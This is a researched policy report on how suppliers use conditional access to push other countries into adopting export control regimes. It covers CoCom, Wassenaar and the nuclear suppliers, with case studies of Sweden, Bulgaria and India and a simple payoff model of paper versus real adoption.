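# Conditional access and the foreign adoption of technology control regimes

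## What counts as conditional access, and what counts as adoption

Conditional access is a bargain between two governments, a supplier and an applicant. The supplier holds something scarce that the applicant wants, such as a technology, a large market or membership in a group of producers. It agrees to share only if the applicant first changes its laws or builds an institution to police the technology. This requirement is the access condition. Governments have struck such bargains over reactor fuel, rocket parts and personal data, and recently over the chips that run artificial intelligence. It is often hard to tell whether the condition changed anything, and whether the new institution polices the technology in practice.

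Many of these bargains concern export controls, which are rules that let certain goods, software or knowledge leave a country only with a government licence. A firm that wants to ship a listed item tells a licensing office who will receive it and for what purpose, and officials decide whether to allow the sale. Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to control than weapons such as tanks. A fermenter, for example, can be used to make vaccines or anthrax, and ordinary industry cannot do without fermenters, so governments check individual sales. Jones and Karreth (2010), in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls*, written for the US State Department, describe this as selective management of a tightly defined set of goods.

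A control in one country achieves little if the buyer can get the same item next door. Supplier states therefore coordinate through technology control regimes, informal groups that agree on what to control and leave each member to apply the list through its own law. There are four main ones:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 governments, sets conditions for exports of nuclear material and equipment, and of dual-use goods that could help to make a bomb.
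- The Australia Group, which Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, counts at 42 states plus the European Union, covers chemical and biological weapons and the means of making them.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, has 35 members and concentrates on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 states, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*.

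All four take decisions by consensus, and in all four each government decides for itself which licences to grant.

### Five prizes

Membership is the most visible reward a regime offers, but its value is easy to overstate. The MTCR partners have stated that joining does not entitle a country to technology from another partner, and their guidelines do not distinguish between sales to members and sales to non-members. A new member gets a vote on the rules, access to the information that members exchange, and some respectability. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) adds that membership can make a country's existing long-range missiles look more legitimate to the other members, which may have mattered to India.

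Supply of the technology itself is a more tangible form of access. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a research centre in Vienna, lists the terms on which the group's members sell nuclear items. A state without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all its nuclear material, not only what it imports. If it re-exports the goods, the same conditions apply to the new recipient, and the original supplier may have to approve the transfer. Further conditions apply to enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can be used to make bomb material.

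A licence exemption is a smaller favour. It lets firms ship controlled goods to a country without applying for a licence each time, so the country gains speed and certainty about goods it might have received anyway. With sanctions relief, the supplier offers to stop a punishment. The United States has used missile sanctions against China, which stayed outside the MTCR but agreed in 1992 to follow its rules. The last type is market access. The European Commission, for instance, can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely.

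These prizes also differ in how easily the supplier can take them back. An exporting government can refuse the next shipment or cancel an exemption on its own authority, but a group that acts only by consensus cannot easily remove a member. Three years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia still belonged to every regime except the Australia Group, which it had never joined. Brockmann describes the other three as increasingly bogged down.

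### Assistance, persuasion and legal duty

Assistance, persuasion and legal duty can all influence a country's export controls without being access conditions. In 2009 the MTCR partners held a technical meeting to explain changes in their control list, and the fifteen non-member countries that came did not have to earn this assistance. The regimes also use persuasion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group urges every government to follow its guidelines, and any government can commit itself to them by writing to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, without applying to join the group. Since 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 has legally obliged every member state to control such exports, whether or not anyone offers a reward.

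A demand is an access condition if an applicant that refuses it loses a specific thing that a specific supplier would otherwise have provided. In practice the four influences overlap. In the same year, a government may attend training, hear speeches, be under a legal duty and seek a seat in a regime, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced its new law.

### Five steps of adoption

Countries can adopt export controls to very different degrees, which this report divides into five steps. The first four follow the usual structure of a national system, as described in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The national implementation of export controls*.

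1. **A law.** Parliament requires licences for certain exports, names the authority that issues them and sets penalties.
2. **A control list kept current.** Officials define the controlled items by technical specification and revise the list as technology changes. Jones and Karreth note that governments traditionally take the four regimes' lists as their starting point.
3. **A staffed licensing office.** People with the right training examine each buyer and each intended use, and call in other ministries when a case is sensitive.
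4. **Inspections and prosecutions.** Customs officers search risky shipments, investigators pursue transfers that never cross a border in a crate, such as emailed designs, and courts punish offenders.
5. **Refusal of a profitable sale to a favoured buyer.** The government blocks an export that its own firms want to make, to a customer or ally that it does not want to offend.

A guide from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) stresses that there is no single model of a control system. It adds outreach to industry to the necessary elements, which is sensible because firms that don't know about the law won't apply for licences.

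Paper adoption means passing the law or creating the office without enforcing the rules when enforcement is costly. Substantive adoption means licensing, inspecting, punishing and, when necessary, refusing sales. Suppliers include this distinction in their admission tests. The Australia Group's *Membership* criteria include legal penalties and a willingness to use them. The MTCR's *Membership* criteria include controls that a government "administers and enforces", and teams from four partner countries visit the applicant's capital. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members must have policies that bar sales of arms or sensitive dual-use goods to countries whose behaviour causes concern, a condition close to the fifth step.

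There is less evidence for the harder steps of adoption. Anyone can read a statute, but outsiders seldom learn of the refused sales that would be the strongest evidence. Wassenaar states report certain dual-use refusals to one another every six months and keep their deliberations confidential. A country may also have few prosecutions simply because it makes and ships few listed goods. The Australia Group avoids part of this problem by admitting only states that manufacture, export or tranship the items it controls.

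### When paper adoption pays

A small calculation shows why a sensible government might stop at the law. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real country. Let access be worth *B* to the applicant. Passing the law costs *c*, and enforcing it costs *k*, which covers salaries, lost sales and angry exporters. A country that adopts only on paper loses access with probability *p*. Then:

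- real adoption pays *B* − *c* − *k*;
- paper adoption pays (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*;
- refusal pays 0.

Set the first expression above the second. The *c* appears on both sides and cancels, and so does one *B*, which leaves *pB* > *k*. Real adoption beats paper adoption only if the expected loss from being caught exceeds the cost of enforcement. With *B* = 100, *c* = 5 and *k* = 30, the payoffs are:

| Chance of losing access (*p*) | Real adoption | Paper adoption | Refusal |
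|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 85 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 45 | 0 |

At 0.1 the government should fake it. At 0.3 it is indifferent, and at 0.5 it should enforce.

Because *c* cancels, help with drafting the law may lead more countries to adopt it but will not move any of them from paper adoption to enforcement. Raising *B* encourages enforcement, but only in proportion to *p*. At a 10 percent chance of losing access, *B* would have to exceed 300 before enforcement was worthwhile.

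The chance *p* is the chance that the supplier notices multiplied by the chance that it then acts. A supplier that notices 60 percent of the time and acts on half of what it notices has a *p* of 0.3. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, political scientists who study how the EU shapes its neighbours, explain why acting is hard. A threat to withhold the reward is credible when the supplier gains little from the applicant's presence and the applicant has no alternative. But the same imbalance makes the promise of the reward less believable, since a supplier with no need of the applicant may not deliver it.

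The calculation covers a single round. If losing access were permanent, the applicant would risk all its future gains, and a smaller *p* would be enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled a repeated game of this kind for tariffs. Two countries start at tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each can retaliate if the other cheats. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Rules that demand more of their signatories therefore need stronger punishment to sustain them.

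### Four explanations for the same law

Suppose a country passes an export control law a year after a supplier offers it access. At least four stories fit.

The external incentives model explains a country's adoption of outside rules as a response to the reward offered for it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat the EU's dealings with candidate members as bargaining in which a government complies if the reward outweighs the domestic cost. Compliance is more likely when rewards are large and prompt, conditions are clear, and threats and promises are credible. *Governance by conditionality* (2004) summarises their comparative case studies across many policy areas in Central and Eastern Europe. These countries took up EU rules selectively before the EU offered membership, and afterwards the conditions became the main reason they adopted them. This is strong evidence that conditions can work,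 but EU membership brings money, votes and a continental market. Membership of a missile regime offers much less, so it may not have the same influence.

The selection effect is the error of crediting a condition for behaviour that the joining states would have shown anyway. Downs and colleagues explain it with a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears about as many mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have chosen easier pieces. States choose treaties similarly, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they signed up to little. The measure that matters is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement moves states from what they would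 have done without it. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, where most emissions cuts came before ratification.

In control regimes, the supplier also does some of the selecting. The Australia Group requires candidates to meet every criterion, without exemptions, so members will have better controls than non-members on the day they join. Because the admission rule produces this difference, a survey that finds it cannot show whether the wish to join led any country to improve its controls.

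A government may also want controls for its own security. The Australia Group began this way. In the 1980s a United Nations investigation of chemical weapons use in the war between Iran and Iraq found that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. Fifteen participants set up the group in 1985 to stop their own firms from supplying such goods again, and no outside supplier rewarded the participants for it. If enforcement brings the country a security benefit *s*, the calculation above favors real adoption when *pB* + *s* > *k*. When *s* alone exceeds *k*, the access condition is unnecessary.

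The last explanation is copying. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, studied why decades of aid to weak governments had produced so little working administration. They borrow the term isomorphic mimicry for organisations that take on the outward form of successful ones elsewhere to hide that they do not function. A later chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, *Looking like a state*, describes this as "looks like" standing in for "does". Donors encourage the mimicry by rewarding the form. A supplier that grants access because a country has passed a statute would also be rewarding the form.

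Mimicry overlaps with paper adoption but can have a different cause. The cheat in the calculation could enforce the rules but chooses not to, while other governments want to enforce them and cannot. Pritchett and colleagues estimate that the fifteen weakest states in their comparison would take an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level of administrative capability at the pace they have kept since independence. This figure extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast, but it illustrates that a parliament can pass a law far faster than a state can build an office to enforce it. For such a country *k* is almost prohibitively high, and a stronger threat would lead it to refuse. Training may not help either, since Pritchett and colleagues argue that it achieves little when the organisation itself is overloaded.

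### Evidence that would tell them apart

Dates are the easiest evidence to gather. If licence refusals and prosecutions were already rising before the offer of access, the offer did not start the rise. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines for what a state would have done anyway, its position when it signed and the trend in the years before, but admit that both are crude. It is better to compare countries that got an offer with countries that did not. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) did this for democracy in 36 countries on the EU's eastern and Mediterranean edges between 1988 and 2004, and found strong effects where the EU offered membership in return for reform. Some selection bias remains, because the EU chose whom to invite.

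A state's behaviour after admission also helps show why it adopted a rule. If incentives alone sustain the rule, enforcement should weaken once the state is admitted, whereas a state acting on its own security interest should keep enforcing it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier tested this on the EU's eastern enlargement, and the result went against their expectation. Between 2008 and 2015, most of the new members received fewer formal warnings from the Commission for breaking EU law than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. Some scholars suspected that this compliance was only formal and that breaches were hidden in daily practice, but studies of how governments applied EU directives did not find the new members generally worse. Their record on democracy was poorer, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute to sanctions that were not credible, because punishing a member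 for breaching democratic standards requires the agreement of all the others. On market rules, the Commission can take a government to court, and the court can fine it. The EU therefore kept some leverage after admission, unlike the MTCR, which has no compliance or verification provisions and leaves its partners to raise doubts with one another bilaterally.

The strongest evidence would come from the fifth step, in the handling of an export that worries the supplier but poses no danger to the applicant. A state that controls exports for its own safety has no reason to block it, and a mimic will let it through or never notice it. If the government stops the shipment despite losing money and annoying the customer, the access condition is probably the reason, especially if similar shipments went out before the offer.

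## Arms and dual-use goods, from the Cold War embargo to the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1949 to today

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly embargoed strategic exports to communist countries. A Swedish firm could earn good money by selling electronics to the Soviet Union, and such a sale worried the US government far more than the Swedish government. In the 1980s, the United States offered countries outside the embargo easier access to American technology if they helped enforce it. Many neutral countries therefore had to choose between that access and unrestricted trade with communist countries.

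### How the embargo committee worked

The allies coordinated the embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By 1990 its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of US export controls, the embargo followed from NATO's military strategy. The alliance decided in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons instead of matching the Warsaw Pact in troops and tanks, and its lead in weapons would shrink if the Pact could buy the same technology.

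CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Under criteria from 1978, a dual-use item was strategic if it was a unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or if the communist countries were so far behind that they could not catch up in a reasonable time during a war. Members decided the lists, the target countries and individual cases by consensus, so any one government could block a decision.

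CoCom controlled more advanced items more tightly. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (National Academies, 1987) describes the levels of control. A government that wanted to sell the most advanced goods had to request an exception, which any other member could veto. CoCom viewed sales of somewhat less advanced goods more favorably if they met set conditions. For simpler items, the exporting government only had to notify the other members 30 days ahead, and for the simplest, it decided alone and submitted monthly statistics. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, members allowed no exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, though they could still allow them for Eastern European countries.

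The members disagreed about how much to control. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany argued for years that the list was too long to be credible. The United States controlled more items than CoCom did and also claimed the right to license re-exports of American goods from other countries, including its allies. All five objected to this claim, and Britain, Canada and France passed laws to protect their sovereignty against it.

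### Why outsiders mattered

The embargo covered only what its members sold, and the Soviet Union had other ways to get Western technology. The CIA estimated in 1985 that Western documents and equipment were helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year, a figure cited in *The Wall Still Stands!* (Corr, 2003), a legal history of US controls.

Finland was an obvious route for embargoed technology to reach the Soviet Union. In 1981 it was the fifth-largest exporter of high technology there, behind West Germany, Japan, France and Italy, according to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen 2019). The KGB had six officers in Helsinki in 1975 whose job was to obtain Western science and technology. In 1979 the Finnish security police suggested in an internal memorandum that substantial amounts of embargoed technology were passing through the country.

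Newly industrialising countries were learning to make the controlled goods themselves. US law required officials to consider whether buyers could get an item of similar quality elsewhere. If buyers could, the Commerce Department might lift the American control unless the foreign producer's government agreed to impose its own. The allies therefore had to bring countries such as South Korea and Singapore into the control system or shorten the list of controlled goods.

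In 1976 a Pentagon task force proposed a harsh answer, which was to sell neutral countries only the technology that the United States would sell to the Soviet Union. The policy of the 1980s was milder. CoCom's members agreed to approach outside governments and ask for five things:

1. import certificates and proof of delivery, so that the exporting country could check where goods had gone;
2. controls on re-exports of CoCom members' goods;
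3. controls on the country's own exports of the same kinds of goods;
4. cooperation with checks on buyers before a licence and after shipment;
5. cooperation in enforcement, including in ports and free-trade zones.

The third demand was the most intrusive because it asked a neutral country to embargo its own products. Some CoCom members disliked pressing it and were reluctant to negotiate at all.

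### The American offer under section 5(k)

The United States rewarded countries whose controls were comparable in practice to CoCom's. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act required officials to treat these countries much like CoCom members when licensing exports. American officials bargained with the nine benefits, granting them in stages as a country put the five elements into effect. One benefit let American firms ship many controlled goods to the country under a general licence, without a separate application for each sale. Another let buyers there re-export goods to CoCom countries without American permission.

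The National Academies study of 1991 gives the dates on which each country received each benefit. Counting them up to December 1990 shows how far each had got:

| Country | First benefit | Benefits received, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| South Korea | none yet | 0 (two scheduled) |

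Only CoCom members could receive the ninth benefit, a new general licence for trade among themselves. Two of the other eight were obsolete. The academies judged that only four of the nine were worth much, so Singapore's two and Sweden's three were mostly symbolic. Switzerland and Finland had all eight benefits open to non-members.

It is less clear how much new control the offer produced. Finland had restricted such sales long before 1987. Finnish firms needed official permission to export anything to the Soviet Union, and the central bank handled every payment, so officials could stop a sensitive re-export without announcing that they were following an American embargo. The Finns said they cooperated because the United States would otherwise retaliate. Jensen-Eriksen adds that they wanted closer ties with the West and less dependence on Moscow. South Korea did no direct trade with the embargoed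 countries because it assumed that the goods would reach North Korea. Rewarding South Korea for this restraint would be a clear case of the selection effect. Its parliament took two years to ratify its 1987 agreement with Washington.

Austria adopted part of the package. In the mid-1980s it controlled re-exports on the country of origin's terms, through voluntary agreements between firms and the government. It restricted exports of Austrian-made goods only to prevent shortages or price swings. This protected American technology while leaving Austrian industry free to sell its own.

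The offer was also weak because CoCom as a group gave outsiders no economic benefit for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing. Most of its members hardly restricted trade with neutral countries, so an applicant that failed to satisfy the United States could still buy from West Germany or Japan. The American threat to restrict trade was effective only where American parts were hard to replace, as they were in much advanced electronics.

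### Sweden

Sweden took part in the embargo from its early years without formally joining it. Countries that received Marshall Plan aid could not send strategic goods to Eastern Europe if the goods were made with American supplies. An agreement reached in Stockholm in June 1951 governed Sweden's compliance with the embargo. The United States tolerated a small volume of sales as long as the Soviet Union did not get the most strategic technology.

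A contract for an air traffic control system in Moscow put this arrangement under strain. Stansaab, owned equally by the Swedish state and Saab-Scania, signed the order in 1975. It was worth about 320 million kronor, and some of the parts needed an American licence. The Swedish business weekly *Veckans Affärer* later reconstructed events from board minutes, in an article translated in JPRS's *West Europe Report* (1981), a US government digest of the foreign press. By autumn 1977 the equipment was ready to ship but the licence had not arrived, and the system had to be working in time for the 1980 Olympics. The board considered finding another source for the parts that the Americans thought too sensitive. The chief executive had meanwhile filed a licence application that left out some functions, prompting one of Saab-Scania's representatives to dissent formally. The magazine concluded that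 the government had broken its technology agreement with the United States. In 1984 Stansaab's successor paid US fines of about $3 million.

Washington then made it harder for Swedish companies to buy American high technology. The Swedish government responded in 1986 with an Ordinance on the Reexport of High Technology. *Teknikembargot mot öststaterna* ("The technology embargo against the Eastern states"), a January 1990 motion by the Green members of parliament Gahrton and Norberg, says that from July 1986 Swedish law treated a breach of American export rules in Sweden as a breach of Swedish rules. In August, according to the motion, a newspaper reported that the United States had struck Sweden off its "smuggling list", and the government invited American inspectors to check that Swedish customs officers were enforcing the rules. The first section 5(k) benefits followed in July 1987.

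The motion attacked the government for betraying Swedish neutrality, so its sponsors had reason to overstate the American role. But the dates fit an access condition well. A half-state-owned company had worked around a licence in the 1970s, the supplier then restricted access, and within a few years the state was policing the supplier's rules. Sweden also had some room to choose how it complied. *Dealing with a High Technology Vulnerability Trap*, a political science article on the affair, describes how the government used informal contacts between firms and officials to shape a policy that it could defend to voters and reconcile with neutrality.

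Sweden's export controls outlasted the embargo. A broader act, which the Swedish government's *Exportkontroll av vissa strategiska produkter* (1998) proposed to parliament, replaced the 1991 act on strategic products. Under the bill, a specialised inspectorate decided on licences, could enter business premises, and was funded by fees from the manufacturers it supervised. Serious offences against some of the rules carried up to four years in prison. The same inspectorate was still the licensing authority in the Swedish government's report for 2020/21. The American condition may explain why Sweden adopted controls without explaining why it kept them after CoCom closed in 1994. Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, and EU law then required controls on dual-use exports.

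### Toshiba, Kongsberg and uneven enforcement by members

While the United States was testing neutral countries' export controls, two CoCom members failed to enforce their own. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got them past Japanese export officials by describing them as a simpler model. A former employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

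Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine only in 1987, after heavy American pressure. Two executives received suspended sentences, and the court fined the company two million yen, or roughly $15,000. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the US market for three years. Japan also raised the penalties in its own law. The pressure came from an ally that controlled a large market, since CoCom itself could not punish its members.

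In January 1988 CoCom set up a working group to define a common standard of licensing and enforcement. Each member submitted an analysis of its own system, and in June 1990 all members agreed to meet the standard in full by April 1991. The National Academies study expressed doubt that anyone could identify specific deficiencies, because members insisted that controls need only be equally effective and judgments of effectiveness were subjective. By then the United States had been grading neutral countries for more than three years but had not certified any country, ally or neutral, as meeting the standard that US law set for nearly licence-free trade.

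### Hungary and the end of CoCom

After communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe, countries that had been targets of the embargo sought access to Western technology. In June 1990 CoCom eased some controls on exports to Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. It promised broader relief to countries that posed less of a threat and had adopted safeguards for the Western technology they imported. Hungary set up a licensing system, and in 1992 it became the first of the three countries to be removed from CoCom's list of embargoed destinations.

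The end of the Cold War alone cannot explain why Hungary went first, because the Soviet threat had faded for all three. Hungary's controls are the more likely reason. The incentive was also unusually strong, because leaving the list opened trade with all 17 members at once, whereas section 5(k) had offered relief from only one. Still, one country over two years is little evidence, and Hungary wanted Western investment and political ties for many other reasons.

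CoCom tried to repeat the bargain on a larger scale in November 1992, when it opened the CoCom Cooperation Forum. The forum brought in the former Soviet republics and Eastern European states and offered them help with export controls and the prospect of wider access to technology. It had little time to work, because CoCom dissolved at the end of March 1994, before its members had agreed on a successor.

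### Wassenaar: membership without a veto

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for Congress published two months later, predicted that the successor would deal with conventional weapons and that agreement on what to control, and why, would be difficult. The Soviet bloc had been a shared target, and without it governments disagreed about which buyers were dangerous. The study advised keeping the talks separate from the regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where members had painstakingly built a consensus.

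The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and several other former targets of the embargo. An applicant has to produce or export arms or industrial equipment, use the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and run fully effective export controls.

Under Wassenaar, members lost the veto they had held in CoCom over individual sales, and they only tell one another about certain transfers and refusals afterwards. One member may approve a sale that another has refused, but for dual-use goods it should notify the group if the refusal was recent. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, had agreed not to undercut each other's refusals of dual-use items. Wassenaar membership therefore gives a country less influence over others' sales than CoCom membership did, and constrains its own sales less.

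Russia's entry shows how little leverage remained once a country had been admitted. In June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a confidential understanding that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish existing deliveries by the end of 1999. In return, the United States would support Russia as a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia withdrew from the understanding in 2000 but remained a member of the Arrangement.

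### Bulgaria's law and Bulgaria's arms sales

Bulgaria's large arms industry had lost its Warsaw Pact customers. In 1995 the country passed a law requiring companies to have a licence to trade in arms and dual-use goods and a permit for each deal. By the time it joined Wassenaar as a founding member the next year, it had, on paper, done what the group asked.

Bulgaria's exports suggest otherwise. A Human Rights Watch investigation published in April 1999 described Bulgarian weapons going to abusive forces and conflict zones, several of them in Africa. In March 2000 a United Nations panel reported that UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement under a UN arms embargo, had obtained most of its recent weapons from Bulgaria. The paperwork named Togo as the buyer. Bulgarian officials said they had relied on the Togolese certificates, which looked genuine, but a working licensing office would have asked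 why a small West African army needed so many weapons. This was paper adoption, or something close to it. Wassenaar had no inspectors and could respond collectively only by unanimous agreement, so *p*, the chance of losing access, was near zero.

Bulgaria tightened its arms export controls once it had the prospect of EU and NATO membership to lose. The EU invited it to open membership talks in December 1999. The government had already aligned itself with the EU's code of conduct on arms exports, and it published a list of embargoed destinations in 2001 and strengthened the law in 2002. That autumn it emerged that Terem, a state-owned company, had shipped parts for armoured vehicles to Syria, and investigators suspected that Iraq was the real customer. Senior defence officials lost their posts within weeks of the summit at which NATO invited Bulgaria to join.

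The difference between 1996 and 2002 supports the idea that large rewards move a government further than small ones, especially when suppliers inspect before granting them. But it does not isolate the cause, because a more reform-minded government had taken office in 1997 and the UN report was embarrassing enough to prompt action by itself. Bulgarian arms still reached banned users after the country joined NATO in 2004 and the EU in 2007. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, reported that Islamic State fighters had Bulgarian arms that foreign governments had bought and passed on, in breach of their promises not to. Bulgaria's controls were better at stopping sales to embargoed buyers than at checking whether other buyers would pass the arms on.

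South Africa set up a cabinet committee to approve arms sales in 1995, soon after apartheid ended, and gave the system its own statute in 2002. It joined Wassenaar only in 2006, so membership is very unlikely to have been the main reason for the system. The prospect of membership more plausibly influenced Mexico, which introduced export permits for dual-use goods in 2011 and joined in January 2012. India's entry in 2017 was part of a larger bargain over nuclear supply.

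### How much practice differs among allies

The 1980s test was whether a country's controls were comparable in practice to those of the allies, which assumes that the allies behave alike. Pryor's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Economics and Security* (2016), examined that assumption for the United States, Britain and Japan. All three are wealthy democracies that belong to every regime, make similar technologies and have close security ties, so they are the countries one would most expect to apply the lists in the same way.

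She compared their exports to China between 1998 and 2014 and interviewed officials and experts on three continents over two years. No database of dual-use trade existed, so she picked technologies that were very likely to need a licence and followed them through trade statistics. She then set out six possible reasons for differences:

- how threatening the exporting country considers China;
- how dangerous the technology is;
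- how much the exporter depends on trade, with China or overall;
- how important the industry is to the exporter's economy;
- how far the defence ministry takes part in licensing;
- whether the technology raises a concern, such as human rights, that an agency with a say in licensing is responsible for.

Pryor's main finding is that countries license exports of the same technology differently. She argues that security and commerce explain only part of the difference and that the organisation of the licensing system also matters. Britain's foreign ministry takes part in licensing and is responsible for human rights, so she expects Britain to be stricter on encryption exports that could help a repressive government. Japan's foreign ministry has a smaller role, and human rights carry less weight in Japanese licensing decisions.

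These explanations are harder to establish than the difference itself. With only three countries, the effect of how involved each defence ministry is rated to be cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between them. Trade statistics also cover only goods that were shipped, not refused applications or firms that never applied because they expected a refusal, so low exports could mean strict officials or weak demand.

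The differences between members are clearer in the case of surveillance software. In December 2013 all 41 Wassenaar members agreed to control certain surveillance systems, after Western products had helped governments abuse human rights during the Arab Spring. Britain and France had proposed the controls, and the EU put them into law in 2014. When the US Commerce Department asked for public comment on its draft rule in 2015, Google, Microsoft, members of Congress and civil society groups objected that it would harm security research. By March 2016 American officials were planning to ask Wassenaar to remove the controls. Any supplier that grades an applicant against "the regime standard" therefore has to choose which member's version to use.

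### Blocked lists since 2022

Disagreement among allies delays controls, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created a more serious obstacle, because Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block any change to its lists. A single member's objection could stop a sale under CoCom, whereas under Wassenaar it can stop a new control and leave the technology uncontrolled.

Since then like-minded members have adopted controls outside the group. Japan and the Netherlands introduced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. Countries including Britain, Canada, France, Spain and the United States have added their own, largely matching controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology. The United States waives some licence requirements for countries that adopt equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the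 EU's common control list to include items on which the regimes had failed to reach a formal decision.

This changes what it means for an applicant to keep its list current, the second step of adoption. A government that copies the Wassenaar list into its law, as suppliers advised for two decades, will now miss some of the technologies those suppliers care about most.

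## Nuclear supply, safeguards conditions and India, 1974 to today

India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement late in a long dispute over reactors and uranium. From the 1970s, a growing number of nuclear suppliers asked buyers to let inspectors see all their nuclear material. In 2005 the suppliers also made a buyer's export controls a criterion of supply. India refused to open all its nuclear material to inspectors, but it gained access to the nuclear trade in 2008, partly by promising to meet the export control criterion.

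### The 1974 test and the first guidelines

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium its scientists had made in a Canadian reactor with heavy water from the United States. Canada and the United States had sold the reactor and heavy water for peaceful purposes, and India described the explosion as peaceful. Hibbs (2024) writes in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the Canadian agreement may have permitted such a device, but the American one ruled it out.

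Suppliers already had some rules under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty commits all its members except five recognised nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons. It also requires exporters to place nuclear goods under safeguards, the inspections carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a country outside the treaty, such as India, these safeguards applied to the imported goods rather than the whole nuclear programme, so inspectors could check an imported reactor and the plutonium it produced, but not a reactor the country had built itself.

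Seven governments, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 to close gaps in nuclear export controls. France's participation mattered because it was a major exporter and had not joined the NPT. The group grew to fifteen and published its guidelines in 1978. Buyers had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on what they bought, protect it against theft and apply the same terms to any resale. The members also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They could not agree to require full-scope safeguards, so a country could still buy a reactor for one site while running a weapons programme at another.

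### The American condition and its competitors

The United States went further by itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, codified in the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, allowed exports of reactors, nuclear fuel and sensitive technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards covered all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities. Congress gave existing customers a grace period of eighteen months to two years and told the president to persuade them to comply. In return, the act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978), listed among its purposes making the United States a reliable supplier to countries with good non-proliferation policies.

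A letter drafted in Gerald Ford's White House, now in the Ford Library, warned that the United States would lack the leverage to make others accept stricter standards unless it was a reliable and competitive supplier.

Some other suppliers were slow to require full-scope safeguards. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) by Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, Canada required them from 1976, Australia and Sweden from 1977, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and the United States from 1978. Japan did so only in 1989 and Germany in 1990. In the mid-1980s, some governments tried and failed to start a discussion of a common rule. Strulak blames the failure on commercial interest rather than the Cold War, since countries on both sides of the East-West divide had tried to revive the group.

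The United States built India's Tarapur power station in the 1960s and promised to fuel it, but India would not accept the full-scope safeguards that the new law required. President Carter waived the requirement so that fuel shipments could continue. In 1982 France, which did not yet require full-scope safeguards, agreed to take over the supply. India kept the station running without opening its other facilities to inspectors.

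The earlier calculation of when a government will adopt a condition assumed that refusal pays nothing. Suppose instead that a rival supplier sells the same goods without the condition, and that this second-best supply is worth *A*. A country that refuses gets *A*, and so does a country that adopts on paper and gets caught. Two things then have to be true before real adoption is worthwhile:

- it must beat refusal, so *B* − *c* − *k* > *A*;
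- it must beat paper adoption, so *p*(*B* − *A*) > *k*.

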